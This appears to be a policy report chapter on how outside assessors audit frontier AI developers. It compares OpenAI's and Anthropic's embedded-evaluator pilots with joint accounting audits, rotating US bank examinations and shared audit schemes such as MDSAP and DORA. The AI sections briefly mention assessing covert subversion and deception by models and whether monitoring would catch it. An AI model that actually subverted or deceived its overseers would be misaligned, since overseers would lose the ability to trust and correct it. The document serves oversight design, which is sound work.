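| Apollo Research | Covert subversion by models | Six people, four months | Agreed models, saved versions from training, data, monitoring systems and staff | Two public reports |
| METR | Misbehaviour in one training run; monitoring later | – | Saved versions, training and test records, monitoring records for that run | Reports to follow |
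| Transluce | Quality of OpenAI's alignment tests | Six weeks on site | Approved models, safety documents and researchers | Findings for OpenAI and the public |
| Goodfire | Internal workings of models in training | – | "Deep access" to internal models and systems | Mainly for OpenAI's researchers; some findings public |

ITPro's account of the agreements mentions no fee for any of the four. OpenAI has written rules on conflicts of interest and "cool off periods" for the pilot, but readers of the eventual reports will still want to know who paid for them.

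The four subjects are closely related. OpenAI says the first assessments concentrate on alignment and safeguards during training and internal use. This falls mostly under unintended system behaviour, one of the four risk areas in *Frontier AI Auditing*. None of the four assessors focuses on the theft of model weights, customers' misuse of a model, or users' emotional dependence on one.

No one is assigned to check how the company makes decisions, either. California sued OpenAI in the week of the announcement, and ITPro reports that the state's attorney general counts 80 incidents showing a "loss of control" and blames a culture that puts growth ahead of safety. Apollo or METR may come across evidence about that culture, but neither has agreed to assess it.

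### What the White House Accord requires

OpenAI presents the pilot as part of its commitments under the White House Accord on Super Intelligence of 29 September 2026. *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to 'self-police' AI development* (Associated Press, 2026) reports that the accord covers internal controls, an external auditor and a board committee. OpenAI describes its own promise as "independent assessments of our safety controls".

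A developer could keep that promise with one evaluator and a narrow brief, so the accord seems to require fewer than four assessors. Mowshowitz finds it plausible that the pilot meets the accord, but he is more concerned about an earlier promise that OpenAI's announcement doesn't mention.

### Access like an employee's

On 12 September 2026, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, pledged to match Anthropic's plan to give outside evaluators employee-level access. An employee can normally ask any colleague a question, read internal discussions and follow a problem from one system to another, but the November terms are much more restrictive.

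*OpenAI to embed six Apollo researchers to assess AI safety* (UA.News, citing TechCrunch) reports that Apollo may examine only agreed claims, models and periods. OpenAI chooses which staff Apollo may talk to, although Apollo can suggest names. OpenAI can withhold information for technical or security reasons or to protect intellectual property, but has agreed not to hide data merely because it is unfavourable.

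Apollo will write one report on training incentives and another on evaluations, internal use and detectability. OpenAI can ask Apollo to remove confidential material, including evidence for a conclusion, but Apollo can then explain how much the removal weakens the report. Apollo considers this right essential to the pilot.

The rule on conversations is stricter. Suppose an engineer tells Apollo that a monitor was switched off for a weekend. Apollo cannot publish that unless OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo establishes it independently, for example from the logs. If OpenAI refuses to confirm it, Apollo can report the refusal and explain how it limits the conclusions. There is a fair reason for the rule, since an engineer may be mistaken, but it gives the company a say over testimony that auditors elsewhere would weigh with other evidence.

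Sydney Von Arx, founder of the AI safety research group Nightingale, says in Boise State Public Radio's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) that the assessors' access is very narrow and that only two of them seem able to talk to employees. She values interviews because staff can point out what an assessor has overlooked. She also objects that no assessor can read OpenAI's internal Slack messages. If an employee outside the approved list approaches Apollo, its team must involve OpenAI before any substantive conversation, so an employee with a complaint about OpenAI may well decide not to approach Apollo.

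OpenAI replied that no standards yet exist for embedded assessments and that it expects to deepen these relationships over time. It added that assessors can ask to speak to people who are not on the list. Lama Ahmad, who leads its work on outside assurance, said the company was giving deep access to some of its most sensitive tools and models, chosen for their importance to the safety claims being assessed.

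This answers part of the criticism. An assessor with a well-defined claim to test may learn more from training records than from thousands of Slack messages. But testing claims doesn't help with problems that nobody thought to put into a claim, which are the main reason to want an employee's freedom to look around. In October, METR proposed access to code and infrastructure comparable to that of an employee studying similar questions. Mother Jones found a footnote in which OpenAI concedes that the agreed scope is "less expansive" than METR's proposal.

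The pilot is still a large improvement on what came before. After the Hugging Face incident, two METR staff and one researcher from another non-profit had six days on site in total, at most 18 working days between them. Apollo's six people will have about 500. The earlier team had so much material to read that it delegated much of the analysis to AI agents, which it considered far less reliable than human researchers. Mowshowitz seems right to welcome the pilot, because nobody was forcing OpenAI to agree to it, and to insist that it falls short of Altman's pledge.

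### Anthropic's arrangement

Anthropic has promised broader access. Its embedded evaluators should be able to observe training, speak to staff and examine how the company builds and deploys its models. The first evaluator is the consulting company Accenture, whose specialist AI business, Faculty, leads the work. This arrangement has its own problem with independence, because Anthropic will pay Accenture directly, according to Tom's Guide's *OpenAI and Anthropic have a plan to stop AI from going rogue*. The article also reports that Anthropic is discussing pilots with non-profits that would use their own money.

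Accenture and Anthropic run a joint business group under a partnership from December 2025. A group of evaluators has argued in an open letter that embedded evaluators should have no other significant commercial business with the developer they assess, and Accenture would fail that test. Anthropic acknowledges that nobody has settled the standards for access, reporting and funding.

METR joined in October with six people and employee-level access. Global Security Mag's *Anthropic grants independent researchers employee-level access to assess AI risks* collected reactions from security companies, which are not neutral because they sell related services. John Strand of Black Hills Information Security called the decision the best news he had seen all week. Jacob Krell of Suzu Labs replied, in effect, that six people with access to everything an employee may read will spend most of their time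 keeping up and will leave something unreviewed.

Krell's point supports some division by subject. OpenAI's assessors can finish their work because each has a limited question. At Anthropic, METR is more likely to notice something unexpected but less likely to cover any one subject fully. A developer could combine the two approaches by giving one team wide access and the others narrow questions.

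METR now works inside both companies, so it may be able to compare them if confidentiality permits. Because there are so few assessors, it will probably become common for one assessor to work inside several companies.

### Who puts OpenAI's four results together?

ITPro describes four separate jobs and no lead assessor, so apparently nobody outside OpenAI has to combine the four teams' findings. OpenAI deals with all four teams and will know the most about the findings overall, but it is also the company being assessed.

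Combining the results matters because each subject bears on the others. Apollo will consider whether strong evaluations bring out subversion, and its material includes OpenAI's evaluation results. Transluce will study whether OpenAI's evaluations detect deception. If Transluce finds that they often miss it, Apollo should put less weight on those results. METR's later work on monitoring similarly bears on Apollo's claim that subversive reasoning would be detectable.

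The order of the work therefore matters too. If Transluce and Apollo start together, Transluce will finish after six weeks, more than two months before Apollo. But Apollo did not give a starting date when it announced the pilot, according to UA.News. If Apollo finishes first, its readers will later need to revise their view of its report.

In the earlier example, Apollo has heard that a monitor was off for a weekend but needs proof. METR has the monitoring records for OpenAI's largest training run and could check in an afternoon, if the incident happened during that run and Apollo is free to ask. A lead assessor could send the question directly to the right team.

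Apollo plans to publish the questions it was unable to assess. If the other three did the same, an outsider could compare the four lists and see which questions nobody had answered. This would make the gaps public after the audits, but nobody would be required to fill them.

### Two auditors for one set of accounts

French law requires a company that publishes consolidated accounts, which cover a whole group of companies, to appoint at least two statutory auditors from separate firms. Shareholders appoint each auditor for six financial years, so managers cannot quickly drop one they find difficult.

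A professional standard called NEP 100 sets out how the auditors share the work. They may not divide the first step, in which each auditor must understand the company and its environment and consider the risk of serious error in the accounts as a whole. They then plan the audit together and allocate the detailed work.

The division must be balanced, so that a large firm doesn't do nearly everything while a small one does little more than sign. The tests in NEP 100 include the estimated hours, so that neither firm's share is out of proportion to the other's, and the experience and qualifications of the two teams.

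Each firm then checks whether the other carried out the agreed procedures, gathered enough evidence and reached conclusions that fit that evidence, and keeps a record of this review in its own file. During the six years, the firms must also exchange some or all of their areas at regular intervals. A firm that audits the foreign subsidiaries for two years and then hands them over, for example, knows that a competitor will soon examine the same books.

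The two firms issue one report, which sets out their different opinions if they disagree. Each firm's signature covers all of the accounts, including the part that firm did not test, so both firms have a strong reason to take the review seriously.

An example with invented percentages shows how much such a review can add. Suppose a firm has a 70 per cent chance of finding a serious error in an area it tests, and a second firm reviewing its work catches 30 per cent of the errors it misses. The chance that at least one of them finds the error rises to 0.7 + 0.3 × 0.3 = 79 per cent. If the second firm instead repeated the entire test, and its mistakes were unrelated to the first firm's, the chance would be 0.7 + 0.3 × 0.7 = 91 per cent. Review will usually cost far less than repetition but find fewer errors. The calculation leaves out problems that a reviewer can find only by reading both files.

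### Do joint audits work better?

The evidence on audit quality is mixed, but the evidence on cost is fairly consistent. Researchers cannot observe audit quality directly, so they often estimate it from "abnormal accruals", which are accounting adjustments larger than a company's business would explain. Large abnormal accruals may mean that managers are overstating profits and auditors are allowing it. The measure is crude, because an unusual year can produce the same pattern without any manipulation.

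The most useful comparison is Denmark, which required listed companies to have two auditors for decades until 2005, when it let them choose one or two. *Consequences of the Abandonment of Mandatory Joint Audit* (Lesage, Ratzinger-Sakel and Kettunen, 2017) studied Danish listed companies outside the financial sector and found that joint audits were associated with higher fees but found no difference in abnormal accruals.

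In *Leaving a joint audit system*, Holm and Thinggaard (2014) found that companies that switched to a single auditor after the repeal paid lower fees in the short term only if one of their two previous firms had dominated the audit. They attribute this to bargaining, because a dominant firm has more reason to offer a discount to keep the client. Part of the saving was therefore probably an introductory price, so it is weak evidence of how much duplicated work costs.

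Comparisons between countries also suggest that joint audits cost more. *Are Joint Audits Associated with Higher Audit Fees?* (André, Broye and colleagues, 2016) compared French listed companies with British and Italian ones, which have single auditors. The French companies paid more for their audits, and their abnormal accruals were no better. But countries differ in many other ways, including their laws and the price of an auditor's time.

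The most favourable evidence for joint audits comes from Sweden, where some companies choose to hire two auditors. *Do Joint Audits Improve Audit Quality?* (Zerni, Haapamäki and colleagues, 2012) found that these companies had more cautious accounts, lower abnormal accruals, better credit ratings and higher audit fees. However, companies that volunteer for a second auditor may well have been more careful already, so the second auditor may not be the reason their accounts are better. The evidence from Denmark after 2005 has the same problem, because the companies with two auditors were those that had decided to keep them.

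In a joint audit, the choice of auditors may matter as much as their number. Francis, Richard and Vanstraelen (2009), in *Assessing France's Joint Audit Requirement*, studied several hundred French listed companies in 2003. Companies were less likely to show accruals that inflated income if one of their two auditors was among the four largest accounting firms, and less likely still if both were. All the companies had two auditors, so the study cannot show whether two are better than one.

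*Do Joint Audits Improve or Impair Audit Quality?* (Deng, Lu and colleagues, 2014) presents a model in which a large and a small firm working together can produce a worse audit than a large firm alone. Each firm has some incentive to leave the effort to the other, and the company can side with whichever is more lenient. The balance rule in NEP 100 looks like a sensible precaution against firms leaving the effort to each other, though firms with balanced hours may still differ in expertise.

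These studies measure the effect of the whole French or Danish package. They don't isolate the effect of reading the other firm's files or of exchanging areas, which are the parts that frontier AI assessors could most easily copy.

### Answering for the whole or for a part

As in a consortium, neither Apollo nor Transluce would have to answer for a flaw that was outside both their remits. A French auditor could not excuse missing a flaw by saying it was outside its remit, because it signs an opinion on all the accounts.

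OpenAI's assessors would have good reason to refuse such a signature today. Two accounting firms have roughly the same skills, follow the same accounting rules and can judge each other's files. Goodfire and METR do different kinds of research, and no common standard defines an acceptable result for either. The teams also contribute unequal amounts of work. Apollo's six people would provide 24 months of staff time, while Transluce would provide nine in its six weeks even if it also sent six people. If the teams exchanged areas, specialist work would sometimes go to people who cannot do it.

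Apollo, METR and Transluce are closer to one another in subject, and cross-review among them looks feasible. Each could read the others' draft findings and the evidence behind them, then note where those findings conflict with its own. The three could also sign a joint page listing what none of them had examined. OpenAI would have to let the teams share confidential material, but all three already work with some of it, so the additional security risk should be modest. Finding the staff time may be harder, especially in a six-week assignment.

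## How do regulators take turns, and does it change what they find?

The two firms in a French audit exchange areas every few years, but both work on the accounts at the same time. For thousands of smaller American banks, a state agency and a federal agency take turns doing the whole examination. Both agencies use the same rating scale, so researchers have been able to check whether a bank's rating depends on which agency examined it.

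### The rules for taking turns

A bank in the United States gets its charter, or licence to operate, from the federal government or from a state. A state-chartered bank has two supervisors, the state's banking department and a federal agency. The federal agency is the Federal Reserve (the Fed) if the bank is a member of the Federal Reserve System, and the Federal Deposit Insurance Corporation (FDIC) if it isn't.

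The basic rule, in Section 1820(d) of the U.S. Code's *Title 12—Banks and Banking*, requires the federal agency to carry out a full on-site examination of every insured bank at least once every 12 months. The agency may skip every other year if it decides that a state examination in the skipped year "carries out the purpose" of the rule. An interagency council issues guidelines for this decision. Rezende (2011), in *How Do Joint Supervisors Examine Financial Institutions?*, notes that federal agencies consider whether the state banking department has an adequate budget and whether the state regulators' association has accredited it.

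The interval can stretch to 18 months. The FDIC's *Basic Examination Concepts and Guidelines* (2025), part of its manual for examiners, gives the conditions:

- The bank has less than $3 billion in assets and is well capitalised.
- At the last examination, its management and its overall condition each received a 1 or a 2. (The scale runs from 1, the best, to 5.)
- No federal regulator has a formal enforcement case or order against it.
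- Nobody has acquired control of it in the past 12 months.

According to the Federal Register's *Expanded Examination Cycle* (2016), regulators raised the asset limit from $500 million to $1 billion that year, so more banks now qualify for the longer wait between examinations.

The FDIC meets each state's banking department to decide who will examine which banks in the coming year. They can divide the banks by rating, size or location, or assign them one by one, and either side can change the schedule at short notice. The law directs federal agencies to use one another's reports, and the states', so that nobody asks a bank for the same information twice. A federal agency can still send its own team during the state's turn in an emergency or if it suspects the bank has broken the law.

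Under the manual, specialist examinations, such as those of a bank's information technology, normally take place alongside the main one. If it is the state's turn and the state doesn't do them, the FDIC doesn't have to either, except for the examination of controls against money laundering. A bank's computer systems could therefore go unexamined until the FDIC's next turn.

### One bank through two cycles

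Suppose an Illinois bank has $150 million in assets, qualifies for the 18-month interval and has the FDIC as its federal regulator. The interval begins when an examination ends, which for scheduling purposes is when the examiner in charge submits the report or 60 days after the examination started, whichever comes first. If every examination takes six weeks and the next one starts as late as the rules allow, examinations start 19½ months apart.

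| Start | Examiner | Overall rating | What happens next |
|---|---|---|---|
| January 2027 | Illinois | 2 | The FDIC accepts the report in place of its own examination |
| Mid-August 2028 | FDIC | 2, with criticism of management | Illinois reads the report and plans its next visit |
| April 2030 | Illinois | 2 | The FDIC accepts the report again |
| Mid-November 2031 | FDIC | 3 | The bank loses the 18-month interval |

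The FDIC's own visits are 39 months apart. If the bank starts making reckless property loans in October 2028, just after the FDIC has left, and the Illinois team misses them in 2030, federal examiners may not see the loan files until late 2031. Until then they get the bank's quarterly financial reports, but those depend on the bank admitting that the loans are bad.

After the bank is rated 3, a regulator must examine it within 12 months. A state examination can meet this requirement only if the bank is stable and improving, an off-site review confirms the rating, and no other information indicates trouble. A bank that has just slipped from a 2 would struggle to meet those conditions, so the FDIC would probably have to return to examine it. If the bank is rated 4 or 5, the FDIC should not rely on the state's examination.

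Regulators seem to depart from their usual schedule when a bank is in danger. *Supervising Failing Banks* (2026), a set of research slides, compares the gaps between examinations of failing banks with those under the normal rotating schedule and concludes that supervisors pay more attention to troubled banks.

Regulators also stop taking turns when a bank is large. *Inconsistent Regulators* (Agarwal, Lucca and colleagues, 2013) describes the limits that applied between 1996 and 2010. The Fed alternated with the states only on banks with less than $10 billion in assets, and the FDIC only on those with less than $250 million. Above $250 million, FDIC and state examiners visited together, and one agency led the examination and assigned the rating. The FDIC now examines some larger, more complex or riskier banks continuously, with targeted reviews through the year and one report at the end.

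### Working alone or together

Rezende distinguishes three kinds of examination. In an independent one, a single agency does the work. In a concurrent one, both agencies examine the bank together but write separate reports. In a joint one, they write a single report.

In 1980, state departments did 79 per cent of their examinations independently, 13 per cent concurrently and 8 per cent jointly. By 2004, they did 70 per cent independently, less than 1 per cent concurrently and 30 per cent jointly. Concurrent examinations probably became rare because a joint one satisfies the same legal minimum with less work.

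States that spent more on supervision examined banks independently more often. In 1992, every state that spent more than $5 million on supervising commercial banks did at least 60 per cent of its examinations independently. All the states that did less than 40 per cent independently spent under $1 million. When the number of banks under FDIC and state supervision in a state rose by 1 per cent, examinations with a federal agency rose by about 0.88 per cent and independent ones by at most 0.58 per cent. Larger banks were more likely to be examined jointly or concurrently.

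A department's budget might reflect its skill as well as its workload, so Rezende also estimated what each state would have earned if it had charged its banks a standard federal fee. The pattern across states held. But the data count examinations by state and leave out those that federal agencies did alone, so they cannot show how regulators made decisions about any particular bank. Still, they suggest that federal examiners step in where a state is short of money or has too many banks. An authority that cannot do a whole examination by itself is poorly suited to taking turns, though it can still contribute to a joint team.

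### Two examiners, the same bank

Comparing state and federal ratings would reveal little about which regulator is stricter, because banks choose their charters. Worse ratings from federal examiners could mean that the examiners are stricter or that their banks are weaker. Agarwal and colleagues cite work by Rezende and others suggesting that banks seek out softer regulators, for example by changing their charters.

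A preset rotation avoids this problem. Both examiners see the same bank, on dates set in advance regardless of its condition. One bank's ratings still wouldn't show that the examiners differ, since its condition could change between visits. But across thousands of banks on different timetables, there is no reason for conditions to keep worsening just before federal examinations and improving just before state ones.

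The researchers checked this as far as they could. In early 1996, the banks that began with a state examiner looked much like those that began with a federal one. Some visits came early or late, often because of mergers or busy examiners, but leaving these cases out did not change the results.

The main comparison covers 45,102 ratings of 6,626 banks between 1996 and 2010. It leaves out banks rated 3 or worse at their previous examination, because they were not eligible to alternate. It also leaves out the roughly 10 per cent of otherwise eligible banks that never changed examiner.

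Federal ratings were on average 0.095 points worse on the five-point scale. Most ratings stay the same from one visit to the next, so even this small gap is about a third of the normal variation in a single bank's ratings. The difference is clearer in the downgrades.

| | By the federal agency | By the state | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Banks shared by the Fed and a state | 476 | 179 | 2.7 |
| Banks shared by the FDIC and a state | 3,189 | 2,102 | 1.5 |
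| All downgrades | 3,665 | 2,281 | 1.6 |
| Downgrades to 3, 4 or 5 | 1,886 | 844 | 2.2 |

Agarwal and colleagues published the final version in the *Quarterly Journal of Economics* in 2014. *Inconsistent Regulators* reports in its abstract that federal regulators downgraded banks "almost twice as frequently" as state ones, which slightly overstates the difference in the 2013 counts. State examiners also gave 55 per cent of the upgrades. The gap between federal and state ratings was widest for management, which depends most on the examiner's judgment, and narrowest for liquidity.

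Banks also reported more bad loans, lower profits and slightly more capital after a federal examination, but their lending grew as fast as before. These changes were small, around 3 to 5 per cent of a bank's normal variation. Some began in the two quarters before the federal team arrived, which suggests that banks prepared for the stricter examiner. If so, the difference between the examiners is larger than the ratings show.

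### Were the federal examiners right?

State regulators objected to some of the study's data and to its authors, two of whom worked in the Federal Reserve System. In *Are State Regulators Too Lax?*, Rehm predicted that the study's "explosive conclusions" would worsen the states' already bad relations with federal agencies. "There is a bias there," Haraf, speaking for the state side, told Rehm, adding that the researchers should have consulted the states. They seem to have done so later, since the 2013 version thanks the state regulators' association for its comments. That version's figures are also slightly more favourable to the states. The Fed's share of downgrades fell from 76 per cent in Rehm's column to 73 per cent in 2013, and the FDIC's fell from 65 to 60 per cent.

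Outsiders would find it hard to repeat the study, because banks may not normally disclose their ratings.

A stricter examiner may not be a more accurate one, so Agarwal and colleagues looked at what happened to the banks. The gap between federal and state ratings was about 40 per cent wider where a state's bank failure rate was one standard deviation (a typical difference between states) higher. This link is fragile, because it almost disappeared when they put all their measures of trouble into one calculation, though the link with the share of "problem banks" remained.

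Individual banks were also more likely to become problem banks later if federal examiners had rated them much worse than state examiners had. A gap one standard deviation wider was associated with a 40 per cent higher likelihood, even after the authors allowed for the bank's earlier ratings and for disagreement in either direction. But a problem bank is one with an overall rating of 4 or 5, so examiners' opinions determine both the gap and the outcome. The authors acknowledge that these results don't prove that lenient examinations caused the trouble.

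Agarwal and colleagues' most relevant test for designing an alternating schedule compares banks before and after their state and federal supervisors began taking turns. Previously, both had examined these banks in every period. In the two years after the change, the banks' ratings improved by about 0.08 points compared with similar federally chartered institutions, and the banks reported fewer bad loans and lower expenses. The researchers conclude that taking turns saved money and made supervision more lenient.

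This assumes that the stricter agency got its way when both were present, which may not always have been true. The paper's introduction describes Washington Mutual, a $300 billion savings institution that failed in 2008 under two federal regulators with overlapping roles. A congressional investigation blamed the failure largely on delayed action caused by the regulators' inconsistent oversight.

### Why were state examiners more lenient?

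The authors tested three explanations. The evidence is strongest for the first, that state examiners want to protect local jobs and lending. The gap widened by about half when a state's unemployment was one standard deviation higher, and it also widened when house prices grew more slowly.

The second is a lack of resources. States that spent more of their budget on training, or had more experienced examiners, gave banks ratings closer to those of federal agencies. The number of examiners per bank made no clear difference.

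The third possible explanation is corruption, including leniency from examiners who hope for a job at a bank. Standard measures of corruption in a state did not predict leniency. States whose examiners often moved to private finance were stricter, perhaps because they had better examiners. An earlier working paper by Agarwal and colleagues named capture by the industry as a partial explanation, but the 2013 version found no support for it, so this part of the study is less settled than the difference in ratings.

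A more favourable reading is that a light state check alternates with a thorough federal one, as a nurse might handle most visits and a doctor the rest. The paper rejects this reading because state examiners often reversed federal downgrades and were most lenient in hard times, when banks most needed a thorough check. The second reason is stronger, because the next examiner after a federal downgrade is normally from the state, so some reversals may only mean that the bank had fixed its problems.

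Turn-taking can expose a lenient examiner. If each agency had kept its own banks, nobody could have told whether low ratings reflected strict examiners or weak banks. But it was researchers who found the leniency, using 15 years of confidential ratings, and in the meantime each bank faced the more lenient examiner every other time. Rotation helps only if someone compares the results and can act on them.

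### What carries over to AI developers?

Bank regulators take turns examining small, healthy banks, but send joint or continuous teams to large, complex or troubled ones. Frontier developers such as OpenAI and Anthropic would not qualify for alternating examinations by this standard, because they are large and complex and no authority has yet rated their health. Continuous examination is a better model for them, with specialists visiting throughout the year and someone responsible for a single report.

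AI regulators also lack a legal basis for taking turns. Federal law explicitly lets a state examination of a bank replace a federal one, but Illinois requires its AI audit every year and could not skip a year just because New York had covered it. The AI Office needs specific grounds to evaluate a model, so it could not promise to evaluate one every second year.

Unequal powers would make some turns nearly worthless. FDIC examiners have access to all of a bank's records and employees. If New York took a turn with the powers it now has, its officials would mostly read what the developer had sent them. A developer that knew this could save its riskier changes for New York's year. Private assessors are better suited to taking turns, provided the developer gives them all the same access.

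Nobody could repeat the banking study on AI developers either. Suppose two bodies took turns auditing five developers, with each developer audited once a year and rated on a five-point scale. If the ratings varied as much as a bank's, and the two bodies' average ratings differed by the same 0.095 points, each body would need about 170 audits for a standard statistical test to have an 80 per cent chance of detecting the difference. That would take 68 years, and the models and the auditors' methods would change long before then. A larger difference would take less time to detect.

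AI auditors have no common rating scale like the one bank regulators adopted in 1979. The Illinois auditor will report whether a developer substantially complied with its own promises, while an assessor such as Apollo tests claims about a model's behaviour. If the first report is favourable and the second is not, readers cannot tell whether one auditor was more lenient or the two examined different questions. A common scale would help, but the banking results suggest that auditors would still disagree most about management, which in an AI company would include whether senior staff act on safety warnings.

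The local bias might carry over to AI audits, because a state that depends on AI companies for jobs and taxes has a reason to be lenient with them, especially in a downturn. But California is home to OpenAI and has just sued it, so an authority's location doesn't reliably predict how strict it will be.

Two of the banking rules would be easy to copy. The first sets out in advance which events end one body's reliance on the other, such as a bad finding, a change of control or an enforcement case. The second lets either body step in out of turn when it suspects a violation.

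The concurrent examination may also be worth reviving. Bank regulators had too many banks, thousands of them, to write two reports on each. With only five developers, two bodies could examine one area together every few years, write separate reports and compare them. If one team found OpenAI's monitoring adequate and the other did not, they could go back to the same logs and find out why.

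## Can one audit serve several authorities?

American bank regulators take turns because each accepts the other's examination for a year. Some authorities go further and let one check count for all of them. American states do this for companies that transfer money, five countries do it for makers of medical devices, and the EU does something similar for the technology companies its banks depend on. The American AI laws allow only a narrow version, in which a developer may follow an equivalent federal standard instead of a state one.

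### One examination for forty states

A company that transfers money across the United States needs licences from most states, and each of those states may want to examine it. So a company with 45 licences could face dozens of examinations of the same ledgers.

In September 2020, the Conference of State Bank Supervisors (CSBS), the association of state financial regulators, announced a programme called "One Company, One Exam". It covered the 78 payments and cryptocurrency companies that operated in at least 40 states and together moved more than $1 trillion a year. According to CSBS's *State Regulators Roll Out One Company, One Exam for Nationwide Payments Firms* (2020), each company would have one comprehensive examination in 2021, meant to satisfy every state's requirements.

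CSBS's *MSB One Company, One Exam*, slides from late 2021, explains how the states organise this for money services businesses (MSBs). A taskforce of state regulators holds a scheduling call with all the states every quarter. One state leads each examination, and the examiner in charge must invite the company's home state to join. In the pilot, the taskforce chose both the company and the examiner in charge. The slides give no fixed rule for choosing the lead state, so the choice probably depends on which states have staff available.

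In 2021, teams came from four states on average, and 43 per cent of the examinations involved five or more. Each team produces one report, though the slides do not cover who signs it or what happens if the team disagrees. Other states can accept the report instead of doing their own examination, and by mid-November 2021 they had agreed to do so 235 times.

No state has to accept the report. The protocol limits independent examinations but doesn't ban them, and states that stay out of a joint examination only "agree to strive" to accept its results. In the pilot, five states examined a national money transmitter and twelve accepted the report. If that company had licences in 40 states, at least 23 of them neither examined it nor accepted the report, although some may not have had an examination due that year.

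CSBS reports a large fall in repeated work, with 48 per cent of examinations classed as redundant in 2016, 32 per cent in 2020 and 7 per cent in 2021. The slides don't define "redundant", and CSBS runs the programme it is measuring. Still, such a steep fall in the programme's first full year is hard to explain without it. The figures don't show whether joint teams find as many problems as separate ones did.

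The programme has continued. CSBS's *Enabling State Coordination* reports that 58 examinations of money services businesses were completed or scheduled in a single year, and that the states have started a similar programme for the largest mortgage companies.

### One private audit for five countries

Medical device regulators check that a manufacturer has a sound quality system, meaning the procedures it uses to design, make and track its products. Australia, Brazil, Canada, Japan and the United States let private firms carry out these checks under the Medical Device Single Audit Program (MDSAP). An international forum of regulators began planning the programme in 2012.

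The manufacturer hires an "auditing organisation", a private certifier that the five regulators have jointly approved. In *Using MDSAP in reliance*, Ishibashi (2026) told an industry workshop that 15 organisations can now do these audits and that 7,357 sites take part. Auditors carried out 31,426 audits in 82 countries between January 2018 and May 2025.

The audit combines ISO 13485, an international standard for quality systems, with each country's own requirements, such as those for product registration and adverse event reporting. A public manual lists the tasks auditors must perform. According to Emergo by UL, the audit must cover the rules of every member country where the manufacturer sells.

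According to *Medical Device Single Audit Program*, each three-year cycle starts with a certification audit, continues with two annual surveillance audits, and ends with a recertification audit.

Before the regulators approve an auditing organisation, they review its documents, visit its offices and watch it carry out three audits. They return for later assessments and watch further audits. Thiago Cunha of Brazil's regulator described this process at the same workshop as Ishibashi. He added that regulators download the audit reports from a shared platform, so they don't depend on the manufacturer to send them.

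Auditors grade each failure to meet a requirement, with 5 as the most serious grade, so a regulator can decide in advance which results it won't rely on. South Korea, an affiliate of the programme, normally waives its own site visit when a manufacturer submits an MDSAP report, but sends inspectors if the report contains a grade 5 finding or at least two grade 4 findings.

The regulators use the same report in different ways. The table covers four of the five members and South Korea.

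| Regulator | What it uses the report for | What it still does itself |
|---|---|---|
| Canada | Device licences, for which the programme is compulsory | Decides on the licence |
| Brazil | The manufacturing certificate that higher-risk devices need | Investigates urgent notices from auditors; can inspect the site or suspend a product |
| Japan | Assessments before approval and at intervals afterwards | Decides on approval |
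| United States | Taking a site off the routine inspection plan | Reviews the report; can inspect if something looks wrong |
| South Korea | Waiving a site visit | Checks Korean requirements separately; visits after serious findings |

Canada relies on the programme most heavily. The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) accepts the report in place of routine visits but keeps the right to make other visits. McCarty (2025), in *Little interest shown in premarket use of MDSAP audits*, found that regulators had joined mostly to check products already on sale, although Brazil and Japan also use the reports before approval.

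The evidence on savings is weaker than the programme's size would suggest. In a 2024 survey in Japan, 85 per cent of responding organisations said they had reduced on-site audits, and 67.5 per cent saw a cost benefit. Ishibashi does not give the number of respondents, but those percentages would fit a sample of 40. The survey also collected opinions from organisations that use the programme and did not measure audit days. South Korea's figures are more concrete but small. In 2025 it received 54 reports or certificates, 40 of which replaced a site visit.

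The programme's effect on the FDA's coverage of foreign factories is clearer. Figures from Kimberly Lewandowski-Walker, the agency's speaker at the workshop, show that only 21 per cent of the FDA's own inspections in 2025 took place abroad, compared with 65 per cent of MDSAP audits. In 2021, during the pandemic, only 1 per cent of FDA inspections were abroad, but 61 per cent of MDSAP audits still were, so the FDA had some information on foreign factories in a year when its own inspectors hardly visited any.

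Countries have been slow to join the Medical Device Single Audit Program (MDSAP), even with a common standard. The EU is still an observer. MedTech Europe's *Call to manufacturers* (2026) asks companies to let European regulators watch audits that combine MDSAP with EU requirements, and reports that Britain and South Korea are interested in full membership.

### A lead overseer for the banks' suppliers

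European banks and insurers rent much of their computing from the same few suppliers. A failure at one of these suppliers could stop payments at many banks, but a national bank supervisor sees only its own banks' contracts. The EU's Digital Operational Resilience Act (DORA), which has applied since January 2025, therefore gives European authorities direct oversight of suppliers they designate as critical.

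Three European Supervisory Authorities (ESAs) share this work: the EBA for banking, EIOPA for insurance and pensions, and ESMA for securities markets. Each supplier has one of them as its lead overseer. According to EIOPA, a separate joint examination team of staff from the ESAs and national authorities assists with each supplier, under a coordinator from the ESAs. The Oversight Forum, a committee that also includes national authorities, prepares decisions and tries to keep the treatment of suppliers consistent.

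The team first assesses the supplier's risks. The lead overseer then draws up an annual plan for that supplier and a multi-year strategic plan. The EU's rules on the teams (Official Journal of the European Union, 2025) are meant to make national authorities' staffing commitments reliable. This matters because a plan is of little use if an authority recalls its specialists halfway through the year.

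Under DORA, the overseers can demand information, inspect suppliers and impose periodic penalty payments. They also issue recommendations, which a supplier may reject if it explains why. They can make a refusal public, and as a last resort national authorities can make banks suspend their use of the service.

On 18 November 2025, the ESAs published their first list of 19 critical suppliers. The law allows the three authorities to divide the role of lead overseer, but the EBA took it for all 19, according to the ESAs' *Joint Committee Annual Report 2025* (2026). Having a single lead matters less than it might seem, because staff from all three authorities work in one joint directorate. The ESAs set up the examination teams by the end of 2025 and prepared draft plans for 2026.

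It is too early to judge the results. *Programma di lavoro ESAs 2026* (Joint Committee of the ESAs, 2025) scheduled the first complete cycle for 2026, and PwC Legal found that the authorities had not yet taken enforcement action against any designated supplier. DORA shows that authorities across many countries can agree on a lead and a joint team, but not yet that such a team finds more than separate ones would.

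Libnanews' *Banks* reports that the European Central Bank plans to tell banks about risks that the overseers identify under DORA, but each bank must still manage its own dependence on the supplier.

European overseers depend on cooperation outside the EU. Britain has a similar regime, with nine designated suppliers. Under a non-binding memorandum with the British authorities, European overseers can inspect a supplier's British premises only if the supplier consents and those authorities do not object, according to Mondaq's *ESAs And UK Regulators Sign Memorandum Of Understanding On Cross Border Oversight*.

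DORA already affects frontier developers indirectly. On 31 July 2026, the ESAs issued a statement on how banks and other financial companies should manage risks from frontier AI. Mondaq's *Frontier AI And DORA* explains that the statement puts no new legal duties on AI developers, but that DORA requires financial companies to include audit and inspection rights in their contracts with technology suppliers. A developer that sells to fifty European banks could receive fifty requests for much the same evidence, so it has its own reason to want one report that all the banks accept.

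### Equivalent federal standards

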